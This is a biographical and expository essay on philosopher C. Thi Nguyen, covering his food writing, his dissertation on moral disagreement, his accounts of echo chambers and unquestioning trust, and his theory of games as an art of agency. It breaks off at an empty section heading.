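# C. Thi Nguyen: Career and Philosophical Work

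## Education, food writing and the UCLA doctorate, to 2011

C. Thi Nguyen is an American philosopher at the University of Utah, known for his work on games, trust, and how scores and rankings affect the people who live by them. His two books are *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), a theory of what players do when they take on a game's goals, and *The Score* (2026), about the damage that scoring systems can do outside games. He has also written articles on echo chambers, groups whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. On his home page, he says his work is connected by an interest in how social structures and technologies shape what people think and value.

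Much of this work belongs to social epistemology. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, and its social branch studies how people gain or lose knowledge through other people, institutions and technologies. For example, it studies beliefs like expecting rain because a meteorologist forecast it. Agency is the capacity to act on goals, but in Nguyen's account of games the word also means a set of goals, abilities and limits that a person can take on, as a chess player does during a match. Autonomy is deciding by one's own judgment rather than someone else's, though philosophers disagree about how strictly to understand it. Aesthetics is the philosophy of art, beauty and taste, and Nguyen applies it to taco trucks as well as modernist novels.

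### Harvard, Boston and the restaurant column

Nguyen, born in 1977 or 1978, reviewed films for the *San Jose Mercury News* as a teenager. He majored in philosophy at Harvard and then worked in the Boston area as a technical writer, a job that paid well but that he hated. He left it for a doctoral programme at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He told the *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, a series on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that philosophy was "a part-time gig for me, a backup to my real work", which was fiction. He wrote two novels in secret during graduate school, and also worked as a food critic for the *Los Angeles Times*.

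The Los Angeles Times ran a column on neighbourhood restaurants called The Find. In *Finding “Finds”* (2008), one of its critics explained that readers sent in tips every day and that the writers followed up most of them. The column's index, *Delicious Deals*, includes Islamic Burmese cooking in Inglewood, Bolivian dishes in Tustin and Uighur mutton kebabs. While Nguyen was a graduate student, a February post on the food blog of the Los Angeles Times (2010) directed readers to his report on Hayat's Kitchen, a Lebanese restaurant. The post praised its American-style French fries in olive oil with cilantro, red pepper flakes and a strong garlic paste.

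Nguyen also co-wrote the Los Angeles Times' *The Find's Best of 2011* (2012) with Linda Burum and Miles Clements. The three picked six restaurants, and the entries have no individual bylines, so the page doesn't show who wrote which. The critics recommend dishes and try to say exactly what is good about them. At Krua Siri, a Thai restaurant in Hollywood, the printed menu is misleading, and a diner has to press the waitress for her favourites before she mentions a separate Thai menu. The squid salad there is both chewy and tender, very sour and slightly fermented, but the sweetness of the squid still comes through.

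His first academic job forced Nguyen to choose between the two careers. He told the Blog of the APA that giving up professional food writing was painful, and that in exchange he swore to let himself write about "weird aesthetics", which he did in his book on games. The two careers overlapped, at least in print. A journal issue dated fall 2010 lists him at Utah Valley University, and the joint restaurant piece came out more than a year later.

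The philosophy Nguyen wrote at UCLA shows little influence from his food writing. "I was trained as a very traditional philosopher," he said in Utah Valley University's *UVU Philosophy Professor Publishes Prolifically*, giving as examples the questions of what is good and how anyone knows it. His dissertation is about the second question.

### *An Ethics of Uncertainty*

In his dissertation, *An Ethics of Uncertainty: Moral Disagreement and Moral Humility*, Nguyen (2011) argues that when someone whose moral judgment deserves respect persistently disagrees with us, the disagreement itself is a reason to be less sure. He grants that there may be something wrong with adopting a new moral belief wholesale from another person. The subtitle therefore describes the dissertation better than some profiles do when they call it a study of moral testimony (believing a moral claim because someone else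 vouches for it).

Nguyen's opponents believe in moral self-sufficiency, the view that one's moral beliefs should rest only on one's own reasoning. Moral isolationists hold the stronger version, that any use of other people's moral opinions is illegitimate and moral judgment should be private from start to finish. Defenders of a milder version, moral self-containment, allow that a friend's objection can prompt a person to re-examine their reasons, and that the friend may even supply a new argument. But they hold that the resulting belief must rest on reasons the person possesses, understands and endorses, and that the friend's continued dissent carries no weight after an honest re-examination. Many thoughtful people would accept this milder view, and Nguyen spends most of his effort on it. He objects that the re-examination relies on the same faculties as the original judgment. If the disagreement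 is a sign that those faculties may have gone wrong, using them again cannot completely settle the matter.

The argument starts from what Nguyen calls unsecured judgments, conclusions that the thinker has not proved from self-evident grounds. Some are raw intuitions, such as that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to divert a trolley. Others follow strictly from a principle that the thinker accepts only because it seems right. Still others apply a good principle by rough estimate. It may be self-evident that three inches is longer than two, but it is not self-evident that one flower is longer than another when the thinker compares them by eye. Most everyday moral judgments are unsecured in one of these ways, and Nguyen suspects that ethical theory will never fully secure them.

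Nguyen uses entitlement theory to answer a sceptic who could take this as grounds for trusting no moral judgment at all. He draws on the epistemology of Crispin Wright, Tyler Burge and James Pryor. If people needed a reason to think a mental ability reliable before trusting it, they could not trust their eyes, because the evidence that eyes work comes from optics and biology, which scientists developed by looking at things. The same problem affects reasoning. Burge points out that anyone following an argument of several steps needs short-term memory to hold the earlier ones, and that writing them down only means relying on sight and reading instead. The requirement would leave people with no reasonable beliefs, not even the belief that the requirement is correct. Entitlement theorists therefore hold that people may trust their abilities without proof, but must withdraw some of that trust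 when evidence of error turns up. Nguyen extends this entitlement to moral judgment because moral judgments often seem to be reports of fact. To most people who see a man beating his dog, the act looks plainly and publicly wrong, not just disagreeable to them.

Nguyen then argues that a person who trusts their own moral judgment on these terms cannot say which ability makes it reliable, and so cannot claim to have more of that ability than other people, who have much the same bodies, upbringing and schooling. Whatever entitles a person to trust themselves therefore entitles them to trust at least some others, and nobody has a prior reason to think their own access to moral truth is better. If two reliable judges contradict each other, each has a reason to doubt both judgments. Scientists already treat conflicting laboratory results this way, as do people comparing old memories, and Nguyen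 finds no reason to treat morality differently.

The case Nguyen knows best involves David, a vegetarian and fellow graduate student in ethics. David ate meat for most of his life and still craves it; he reasoned his way out of it slowly, with lapses. Nguyen eats meat. Both think animal suffering matters, and Nguyen tries to avoid veal from cruelly treated calves, but they disagree about whether it is wrong to raise and kill animals for the pleasure of eating them. Nguyen has heard David's arguments and finds them unconvincing. An isolationist in his position would have ignored David's opinion. A self-contained thinker would listen to David, review the arguments, reject them again and keep eating meat with a clear conscience. Nguyen thinks the disagreement still matters after that review, because someone as careful as he is, with similar training and many of the same values, has weighed the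 same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. In his view, both he and David should therefore hold their opinions a little less firmly.

David's disagreement counts because he is a moral peer, someone roughly as sensitive, rational and trustworthy in moral matters as oneself. Nguyen complains that philosophers writing on moral disagreement have preferred cases of saints disagreeing with psychopaths, in which the saint has almost nothing to learn. A NASA physicist can ignore a cultist in a foil hat but has to worry when other physicists dissent. The disagreement's persistence also matters, because a new disagreement has many innocent explanations. Nguyen's background as a food critic shows in his example of a man who is certain that Los Angeles has no good tea, then hears a colleague praise a cup from down the street. She may mean cheap and fast by "good", or she may have drunk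 less tea than he has. As each explanation fails, he increasingly doubts his palate, hers, and the idea that there are facts about good tea at all.

Nguyen holds that someone can be a peer even if one cannot understand their view. His father, whom he describes as kind and thoughtful, finds it obvious that tradition is a major source of value, and Nguyen cannot imagine what it would be like to feel that. A self-contained thinker could do very little with such a disagreement without understanding the other side's reasons, but Nguyen still counts it as evidence.

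Nguyen argues only that disagreement should make us less confident. He suspects that it can never oblige anyone to suspend a belief, but admits that he has not shown this. The suspicion is difficult to reconcile with his premises. If he and David are equally reliable and neither has better access to the truth, it is hard to see what reason either has to keep his own view, other than that it is his. Doubt can still have practical effects without suspension of belief. A shaky belief about when the bus will come is good enough to act on, but taking a life or ordering a nuclear strike calls for far more certainty, so a doubt too small to overturn the belief may be enough reason not to act. Nguyen leaves the principles connecting certainty to action for later research, so his argument does not establish whether the meat-eater should stop eating meat.

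### The charge of obedience

People despise the soldier who only follows orders. Someone who becomes less sure of a moral conviction because others do not share it can seem to be doing a milder version of the same thing. A critic who makes this objection can accept that disagreement is good evidence and still say that it is wrong to use it. In *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, published in *Philosophical Topics*, Nguyen (2010) compares such evidence to a bloody knife that police take from a house without a warrant. The knife may well point to guilt, but the court should ignore it.

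For the sake of argument, Nguyen accepts one of the strictest accounts of autonomy, from Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism*. Wolff's autonomous person never does something merely because someone commanded it. Such a person may learn about morality as a mathematician learns from colleagues, by following a proof and seeing that it works, but may not simply take others' word for it, as people do with an explorer's reports of places they cannot see. Nguyen then asks what is wrong with the soldier and finds that the obvious answers fail. The soldier may not know the reason for each order, but a driver following a friend's car through a strange town does not know the reason for each turn either. He may not know the overall goal, but neither does a man whose girlfriend leads him blindfolded to a birthday surprise. His obedience also has limits, since he would probably refuse to burn down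 his grandparents' retirement home.

If the friend's car runs a red light, the driver behind has to decide whether to run it too, and cannot excuse himself by saying he was only following. He takes information from the car in front but approves his own actions, which Nguyen calls guidance. The soldier, by contrast, lets his officer approve his actions and tries to hand over responsibility for them too.

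One can obey a friend's moral opinion or use it to check one's own judgment. Adopting the opinion on the spot is obedience. Checking means treating it as a psychological fact, that a reliable person believes such and such, and drawing a conclusion about how well one's own judgment is working. A student who must hand in original mathematics homework cheats by copying a partner's answer, but does nothing wrong by comparing answers and growing suspicious of both when they differ. Nguyen holds that the suspicion raised by a friend's moral disagreement is not itself a moral verdict. It resembles finding out that one was on drugs when one condemned a friend, which would also be a reason to think again. The self-checker has done the moral reasoning in full before checking it, while the obedient soldier has skipped it. In the dissertation, Nguyen calls the procedure "virtually the antithesis" of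 obedience, because the wish to get morality right motivates both the checking and the contempt for blind obedience.

The article also responds to Philip Nickel, who holds that moral judgment must proceed from the judge's own understanding. Nguyen similarly argues that someone who has weighed the reasons and then lost some confidence on meeting dissent still grasps those reasons as well as before, and now has a better idea of how far to rely on their own weighing.

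This seems a sufficient answer to the comparison with the soldier. The claim that information about reliability is "entirely nonmoral" is shakier. Before David's dissent can count as evidence, Nguyen has to judge that David is good at telling right from wrong, which is difficult to do without drawing on his own moral views. He concedes that he cannot say exactly where the line between moral and nonmoral content falls, and relies on clear examples. The dissertation's appeal to the general likeness of human minds avoids this difficulty but counts too many people as peers, since a psychopath may also have a normal upbringing and a good education. Choosing peers by how much they agree with oneself would exclude the psychopath, but also the honest critics who disagree most deeply. Nguyen lists the limits of peerhood among the questions he had not settled, and asks whether care and thoughtfulness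 might be enough to make someone a peer despite disagreement on many particular judgments.

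## Utah Valley University and the work on trust and echo chambers

Nguyen taught at Utah Valley University, a public university in Orem, from about 2010 until mid-2020. His 2010 article on autonomy lists that affiliation, and an author note at the bookseller Hugendubel places him at the University of Utah as of July 2020. According to one account, he worked as an adjunct after his doctorate, but a separate adjunct period is hard to fit in because he was already affiliated with Utah Valley before he finished his dissertation in 2011. He may have started there as an adjunct, but the journal does not give his rank. A post on the gCaptain forum, *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes him as an assistant professor there, and Conversational Leadership's *C Thi Nguyen* describes him as an associate professor. Neither page dates the promotion.

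Nguyen's career was still insecure after he took the job. He told the Blog of the APA that he couldn't get anything published, and that his work on games and echo chambers kept being rejected. Reviewers wrote that the work was "not of real philosophical interest" and seldom criticised its arguments. Although he loved philosophy, he began to think he was not welcome in it. Unsure whether to leave the profession, he showed a mentor the draft of his book on games and the novel he was writing. The mentor found the novel well written but familiar, and said the games draft was unlike anything he had read in philosophy. Nguyen stayed in the profession.

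Although the reviewers had a low opinion of Nguyen's work on echo chambers, *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) calls his account "very influential". Researchers had been using terms such as "echo chamber" in so many ways, sometimes without defining them, that their findings were often impossible to compare.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

In "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles" (*Episteme*, 2018), Nguyen distinguishes two structures that most writers had treated as one. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views because their network leaves those views out. In an echo chamber, people may hear other views often but have learned to distrust those who hold them.

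Bubbles can easily form by accident. People choose Facebook friends they like, who tend to be similar to them, and then get their news from the same network. Nguyen imagines having a network made up entirely of professors of aesthetics, all intelligent and reliable. He would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art, but he could miss what was happening in rap, or that his country was sliding into fascism. None of the professors has done anything wrong, but the network as a whole has poor coverage. A state can make the gaps worse by censoring the news, and a search engine can do so by tailoring its results to each user with methods that the user can't inspect and so can't allow for.

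A bubble also makes its members too confident. In his dissertation, Nguyen had treated agreement and disagreement as evidence of how well a person is thinking. Agreement is poor evidence when the person has selected the people who agree. Someone who believes in the Paleo diet and picks advisers because they share that belief should learn very little from their agreement, even if each adviser reached the belief independently.

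Nguyen takes his account of echo chambers from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, whose 2008 study examined the American talk radio host Rush Limbaugh and the news team at Fox News. They argued that Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, gave his listeners a private vocabulary, and explained away opposing views in ways that cast doubt on the honesty of anyone who held them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community with a large gap in trust between members and outsiders, which the community creates by discrediting outsiders and raising the standing of insiders. Members must share certain core beliefs, some of which justify the gap.

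Disagreement from outside can strengthen such a community. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that these outsiders will call the group a cult. When they do, they confirm the prediction, and the followers have some reason to trust their leader more. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. Nguyen sees something similar in Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a Washington pizza restaurant. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum devoted to the theory, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up. Others on the forum decided that he was a paid actor and took his report of finding no children as further proof of the conspiracy.

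Climate change denial shows how people in the two structures respond differently to the same evidence. Suppose a woman doubts climate change because her friends and news sources rarely mention the research. If a colleague sends her a good summary, she can read it and change her mind, because she has no particular reason to distrust the colleague or the scientists. Now suppose she belongs to an echo chamber whose members believe that climate scientists are corrupt and all repeat a single invented story. She may already know the scientists' claims well, and she sees the summary as more propaganda. If her group warned her that outsiders would send such things, receiving it might make her trust the group more.

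Giving her the raw data would not help, because almost nobody can assess it alone. Nguyen believes in climate change because he trusts science journalists, who trust the institutions that certify scientists. Even a climatologist who has analysed the samples relies on statisticians, chemists and the people who wrote the software. Nguyen therefore rejects the idea that people in a "post-truth" era have stopped caring about evidence. Many may care a great deal but trust the wrong people to supply it.

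The distinction also lets him answer social scientists who doubt that echo chambers exist. James Nelson and James Webster found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same media sites and spend similar amounts of time on them. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since members of an echo chamber can have plenty of contact with outside sources. He is right about that, but he still needs evidence about trust, and most of what he offers comes from Jamieson and Cappella's study of talk radio, which was a decade old when he wrote. He shows how exposure to other views could strengthen an echo chamber, but not how often this happens.

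### Blame and escape

Nguyen blames people in bubbles for epistemic laziness if they didn't look for missing information that was available. He also blames those who deliberately build echo chambers, and adults who give up a wide range of good sources for the comfort of belonging to one. He is much less sure about blaming people who grew up in an echo chamber.

Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. A child can reasonably trust such people. The teenager enters the wider world with beliefs about which sources are honest, and uses those beliefs to judge new sources. They may be curious and hard-working, investigate experts instead of accepting them blindly, and revise their opinions when predictions fail or succeed, but all this effort takes them further from the truth. Quassim Cassam, a philosopher who studies intellectual vices, attributes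 the beliefs of a fictional conspiracy theorist named Oliver to gullibility and prejudice. Nguyen agrees that some people are like Oliver, but he thinks the teenager could arrive at similar beliefs through good habits of thought, in which case much of the responsibility belongs to the social structure.

The teenager's trouble comes from the order in which they met the evidence. If they had heard a wide range of sources first, they would probably have found the echo chamber's claims absurd. Nguyen's remedy is a "social epistemic reboot." The teenager would suspend all their beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and then rebuild them by giving everyone's testimony an equal initial hearing. Descartes also tried to discard all his beliefs, but he meant to accept only what was certain.

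Members of an echo chamber seem to have little reason to begin such a reboot, since they already have an explanation for every objection. Nguyen finds a clue in the life of Derek Black, who was groomed from childhood by a neo-Nazi father to lead the movement. Almost everyone at Black's college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, invited Black to Shabbat dinners. Stevenson gradually won Black's trust, and Black left white nationalism and spent years building a new view of the world. Nguyen concludes that outsiders should try to repair trust before they present facts. A single case can't show how often this works, and Nguyen admits he doesn't know how to cultivate such trust reliably.

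The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2021 that the structures that make up echo chambers are morally and epistemically neutral. If so, any fault in a particular echo chamber must come from something else, such as the falsehoods its leaders teach. Later critics have extended this objection to Nguyen's definition, which is harder to challenge in this way because it includes distrust. Nguyen already grants part of the point in his article. He says that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine the truth. He locates the fault in discrediting outsiders just for being outsiders, whatever their merits. But his formal definition omits that condition, so it could cover a resistance cell that rightly distrusts its neighbours. He would have to either add the condition or accept that some echo chambers do no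 harm.

Members of an echo chamber want the truth but trust the wrong sources for it. In "Moral Outrage Porn", Nguyen and Bekka Williams discuss people who want gratification instead. They use "porn" broadly, as in "food porn", for images or stories that people use for quick gratification while avoiding the burdens of the real thing. Moral outrage porn gives its audience the pleasure of outrage without the work of finding out what happened or doing anything about it. The University of Utah's *Department News* reports that the paper appeared on a list of the ten best philosophy articles of 2020, the second year in a row that one of Nguyen's essays had done so.

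### Trust in ropes and phones

Echo chambers exploit people's need to trust sources they can't check. Nguyen examined that kind of trust in a paper published in *Oxford Studies in Epistemology* in 2022. The paper had received an honorable mention for the 2019 Marc Sanders Prize in Epistemology, according to Utah Valley University.

Nguyen begins *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* with Annette Baier, whose work framed most later philosophy of trust. Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. If a colleague walks past Nguyen's office every day at five to twelve, Nguyen may come to rely on this as his signal to go and teach. If one day the colleague doesn't appear, Nguyen may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot, Nguyen would feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, and held that people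 can rely on objects but can trust only other people, whose goodwill they count on.

Later philosophers changed the details. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill. Karen Jones holds that when someone counts on a trustworthy person to do something, that person treats this as a reason to do it. Katherine Hawley holds that to trust people is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a standard answer, that trust involves optimism that the other person will take care of things as entrusted. These accounts fit trust between people, but not trust in objects such as a climbing rope, which has no goodwill and makes no commitments.

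Climbers speak of trusting their ropes, and Nguyen, who climbs, thinks they mean something more than reliance. A beginner halfway up a wall already relies on the rope to stay alive, and may have read that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but still can't stop worrying. The climbing instructor Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off a little above their last anchor point, over and over, until falling bores them. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, but the practice lets them forget about the rope and concentrate on the climb.

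Nguyen calls this attitude unquestioning trust. A person who trusts something in this way is disposed both to accept that it will do its job and to turn aside questions about whether it will. He models the two dispositions on Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone intends to do something and also intends not to be deflected from it. Such trust, like a resolution, saves people's limited mental effort. Strong enough evidence can still break the trust, and a person can keep it while asking general questions. A researcher who studies how often people misremember still trusts her own memory if she turns up for the doctor's appointment she remembers making.

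This kind of trust can also apply to people. After another driver swerved across a highway and hit his car head-on, Nguyen still had the same opinion of the average driver and still had to rely on other drivers. But he could no longer drive without worrying about them. His toddler also shows this kind of trust when he eats whatever his father hands him, since he seems unlikely to attribute a commitment to his father first. Nguyen wants to add a form of trust that accounts based on goodwill or commitment miss, not to replace those accounts.

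Nguyen still has to explain how an object could betray anyone. He starts with people's own bodies and minds. People feel betrayed when their hands shake or their memory fails, although neither ever promised them anything, because something they had treated as part of themselves has stopped working as a part. Nguyen thinks people come to treat some objects in much the same way. He is annoyed when a bookshelf collapses, but he reacts more sharply when his car's steering fails or his phone starts scrolling at random, because he had made the device part of how he moves or thinks.

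Many philosophers who work on trust find it bizarre to speak of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen responds with the testimony of people who have lived through earthquakes and wars, and suggests that most philosophers have led "pretty cushy lives". He adds that even if the word is a metaphor, people must have some reason for using it. This is weaker than his original claim, and he later describes the reaction as betrayal "or something very close to it". The weaker claim is enough for his argument about technology, which depends on people ceasing to check things, not on what they call their feelings when those things fail.

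Sanford Goldberg offered a rival explanation in 2017. In his view, someone who feels betrayed by an iPhone is really holding the company that designed it accountable. Nguyen replies that nobody designed the ground, and that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. He also points out that engineers often don't understand how the machine learning systems they build work. This point is weaker than the rope example, because a company can be answerable for a product it sells without understanding it, so users might well direct their sense of betrayal at the company, as Goldberg says.

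### Trusting technology too readily

Nguyen presented the argument to a general audience in *How much should we trust technology?* (New Statesman, 2021). His example is a shopping list that he and his spouse share in a Google document. In the shop he buys everything on it, often without remembering who added what. By trusting the list, he lets his spouse's entries guide some of his actions directly, as his own memory might. He also depends on Google to keep the list as they left it.

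Some philosophers describe tools as extensions of the mind. Nguyen thinks this may be right for a paper notebook but not for Google Search. Users can't fully absorb Search into their minds because a company controls it and keeps changing how it works. He prefers to say that users outsource part of their agency by letting Search direct their attention, in ways Google can change without their noticing. They also have little idea whom they are depending on, since Search draws on components from thousands of researchers and institutions. Someone who adopts a Fitbit's measures as their definition of health has outsourced some of their values as well, a danger Nguyen explored much further in his later work on metrics.

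He therefore proposes the idea of a new kind of gullibility. A gullible person in the traditional sense believes whatever people say. A technologically gullible person eagerly builds each device or service into their life without asking how it will change what they notice and want. Such a person can go wrong even if the device is accurate. For example, a fitness tracker may count steps perfectly and still lead its owner to care too much about steps.

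Nguyen asks people to understand how vulnerable a technology will make them before they adopt it. He does not recommend constant suspicion, which he says would be mentally exhausting. His advice is of little help to someone who already depends on a phone, and he gives no test for how much trust a particular technology deserves. His account does allow a partial remedy, in which a person uses today's search results without question but sometimes stops to ask who controls the rankings and how they have changed. Similarly, the memory researcher can doubt memory in general while trusting each thing she remembers.

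In June 2023, Nguyen announced a new paper, "Hostile Epistemology", according to upcarta's *C Thi Nguyen*. The paper widens the subject from echo chambers and devices to any environment that exploits the limits of human thinking. People with little time and attention have to take shortcuts, such as trusting experts they can't assess or ending an inquiry once the answer seems clear. An environment can exploit these shortcuts, as an echo chamber exploits the need to trust. Even careful people need shortcuts, so better habits of thought can protect them only partially, and the environment also has to be fixed.

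## Games: Agency as Art, its prizes and the move to the University of Utah

Nguyen's theory of games began outside academic philosophy. As a graduate student he stayed up late playing board games with a friend, David Ebrey, and afterwards the two tried to work out why one game was fascinating and another tedious. He began posting reviews on BoardGameGeek, an online forum. He told the Blog of the APA that, looking back, he realised its members had spent years trying to invent a language of criticism for games.

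When Nguyen later taught a unit on games in an aesthetics class, the academic literature disappointed him. Most of it defended games by comparing them to something more respectable. *Games* mentions theories that treat them as fiction, interactive cinema, conceptual art and a way of making arguments. Ian Bogost, who holds the last view, discusses a game in which the player runs McDonald's and finds that no strategy both maximises profit and protects the environment. Nguyen agrees that games can do all these things. But such theories seldom mention obstacles or struggle, and they praise only games that may not be very interesting to play.

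Nguyen then heard a talk by the German board game designer Reiner Knizia, who said the point system was his most important tool because he used it to tell players what to care about. Nguyen took the book's central idea from this: a designer gives players something to want as well as things to do, and so shapes who they are during the game. He had planned a single paper, but he kept needing fifteen thousand words of explanation before he could make his next point. The first draft of the book had all the arguments but no jokes, and he rewrote it almost from scratch because he thought a book about games had to be fun.

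### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

Nguyen starts from Bernard Suits, whose book *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Marathon runners want to reach the finish line, but they don't take a taxi, and basketball players don't use a ladder to drop the ball through the hoop. If those results had value on their own, people would get them by the quickest means. Nguyen agrees with critics that the definition doesn't cover all games, as Suits thought it did, because make-believe and some storytelling games involve no struggle. He applies it only to the many games that fit.

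He then separates a game's goal, which players aim at while playing, from their purpose, which is their reason for playing at all. Someone who starts a game of charades to amuse friends, and then competes so fiercely that everyone is miserable, may win without achieving that purpose. In achievement play, winning is worth something to the player, either in itself or for the money or fame it brings. In striving play, the player temporarily takes on a wish to win for the sake of the struggle, which reverses the usual practice of choosing means for the sake of an end.

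Nguyen and his spouse took up racquetball to keep fit. He tries as hard as he can to win each match, but he says he would turn down free lessons because they would make him much better than her and spoil the matches for both of them. An achievement player, who plays for the value of winning, ought to accept the lessons.

Many people told Nguyen that striving play was psychologically impossible and that he had invented it to fill a hole in his theory. He first answered with ten pages of technical argument that he could barely hold in his head. Then he thought of Twister, a party game in which players put their hands and feet on coloured spots on a mat until they lose their balance. The fun comes when everyone collapses, but a fall is funny only if the players were trying to stay up. They therefore have to take on the wish to win, not for the value of winning but for the sake of something in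 the attempt, which shows that striving play exists. Nguyen ran victory laps around the room, deleted the ten pages and put in a paragraph on what he calls "stupid games". Another is Telephone, in which a whispered message comes out garbled, and which is funny only if everyone tried to pass it on correctly.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that striving play can't happen, but it doesn't show how completely a player can forget the larger purpose, since Twister players might keep the joke in mind the whole time. For the stronger claim, Nguyen tells of a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly. Whenever the father was about to lose, the boy slipped him some money to keep the game going. That would be sensible if players always kept in mind that they were playing for pleasure. The story is funny because the boy has missed that games absorb people only if winning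 seems to matter for its own sake while they play. Nguyen concludes that agency can have layers. In the inner layer, the player cares only about winning, while in the outer layer, which includes their lasting values, they choose the game and drop its goal afterwards.

### The designer's medium

Nguyen describes friends opening a new board game and sorting its green, blue and gold tokens into piles. The tokens mean nothing to them, and if his dog ate the blue ones, they could use pennies instead. Then they read in the rulebook that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. During the game, a player can sweat over a shortage of green tokens. When it ends, the players scoop all the tokens into a plastic bag.

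A game designer chooses a goal, a set of abilities and an environment for the player to struggle against. In *Super Mario Brothers*, for example, the player can jump just far enough to cope with the chasms. Designers shape play through controls as well as rules. In one video game, two players control a single character by shouting into microphones, and it would feel very different with buttons. Nguyen therefore says that designers work in the medium of agency, as poets work in language. In his view, a designer can also get a fine effect by allowing very few choices, so giving players more freedom does not necessarily make a game better.

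One of his main examples is *Sign*, a live role-playing game based on deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a sign language at a school meant to teach them lip-reading. Each player receives a private truth to communicate, such as the fear that a pet cat feels abandoned. The players stay silent throughout. In each of three rounds, they each invent one sign and then try to converse, marking their hands with a pen whenever they feel misunderstood. Nguyen added a rule that nobody may reveal their truth afterwards, so the players never learn whether they succeeded. His group thinks this improves the game. The rule would be absurd if the players had any lasting interest in succeeding, but it makes sense if they play for the experience of struggling to be understood.

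Nguyen calls painting and novels "object arts" because the artist puts the beauty into a thing for others to admire. He calls games a "process art", in which the player's own actions can be elegant, thrilling or comically clumsy. Spectators can admire a climber's movement, but the climber also feels that their abilities are only just enough for the climb. Nguyen counts this harmony between a person and a challenge as one of the main beauties of play. It is rare in ordinary life, where nobody designed tasks such as curing cancer or grading student papers to suit human abilities.

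Games also record ways of acting so that people can pass them on, as novels do with experiences their readers never had. Nguyen calls the collection a "library of agency". He credits chess with teaching him a focused, tactical frame of mind, and *Tetris* with the one he needs for packing the trunk of his car. Each game joins a particular interest to a particular set of abilities, so the library holds more than skills. Moving between games also gives people practice in changing roles, such as from professional to parent. He compares games to yoga, in which following strict instructions for a while helps people find movements outside their habits. He argues that games can serve autonomy in this way, but in the closing chapters he warns against expecting the rest of life to have such clear goals.

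### Is it beauty or achievement?

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in 2006 that games are valuable mainly as difficult achievements. Nguyen objected in the book that difficulty is commonplace, and that science offers it along with truth. Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, replies that beauty is commonplace too. He agrees that players have valuable aesthetic experiences, but denies that these are the main value of play. He argues that a novice who needs all their strength for an easy climb has as much harmony with the rock as an expert on a far harder one. If that harmony is what matters, the expert's climb is no better and the novice has no reason to improve. Athletes may also be unaware of the beauty they produce. The American football player Gale Sayers said he made his famous runs without thinking, and a basketball player who admired his own harmony with the world during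 a last-second shot would probably miss.

In *Defending Games*, Nguyen accepts that the novice may have the more valuable inner experience, even though spectators would rather watch the expert. Most people who buy video games play them badly, with nobody watching, and he thinks a theory should explain why they play. He also notes that climbing guidebooks usually rate each climb for both difficulty and quality. Some easy climbs have four stars for quality and some hard ones have none, and many visiting climbers look for the starred ones. This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't make a game worth playing, but it doesn't settle whether beauty matters more than achievement when a game offers both.

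Hurka ends with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give someone all the sensations of a great climb while they sat still. If the value of climbing lay in aesthetic experience, time on the machine would be worth nearly as much as the climb. Nguyen's reply to Hurka doesn't address this, but his contribution to a 2021 symposium on the book in the *Journal of the Philosophy of Sport* provides the basis for an answer. In the same symposium, Bartel (2021) objects in *Art, Aesthetics, and the Medium* that aesthetic qualities belong to objects, not to anyone's experience. Nguyen (2021) answers in *The opacity of play* that the elegance of a climb is in the climber's movement, not in the climber's experience of it. Nobody moves on the machine, so there is no elegance to experience. But this answer makes the value of play depend partly on really doing something, as Hurka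 insists.

### How absorbed are players?

Other contributors to the symposium doubted that players forget their larger purpose as fully as Nguyen had described. Adrian Currie imagined a party playing Bag On Your Head, in which people with paper bags over their heads try to pull off one another's bags. A rich friend then offers the winner a collection of Fabergé eggs, and the players turn serious and stop having fun. If striving players already wanted to win just as achievement players do, the prize should have changed nothing. Nguyen grants that in casual play the larger purpose often influences the game. He says he meant only to show that complete absorption is possible, and that it is easiest to find in serious tournaments.

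Stephanie Patridge raised a moral problem. When a newcomer to a board game makes a ruinous mistake in the opening moves, a considerate player lets it pass, but a player absorbed in winning would have no motive to do so. Nguyen replies by adding a "flickering" agent, someone who surfaces from the game now and then, checks how everyone is doing, adopts a new limit such as sparing the newcomer, and becomes absorbed again. He admits that players often surface because they have noticed someone's misery, so they must have been monitoring the others to some extent all along, through an outer layer of agency. He compares this layer to a computer's operating system running behind a program. This is more believable than the original theory, but it makes absorption a matter of degree.

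Emily Ryall pointed out that players can get stuck, wanting to stop in the outer layer of their agency but to continue in the inner one. Nguyen agrees, and says that a problem with the computer game *Civilization IV* nearly ended his career and that he is no longer allowed to play it. But he thinks the natural end of a game usually gives players a chance to ask whether it was worth their time. Michael Ridge argued that games widen people's autonomy only if they play in a playful spirit. Nguyen thinks that caring intensely about a goal and then setting it aside encourages reflection, whatever the player's mood. How often it does so is a psychological question, which he answers mainly with examples.

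### Are games special?

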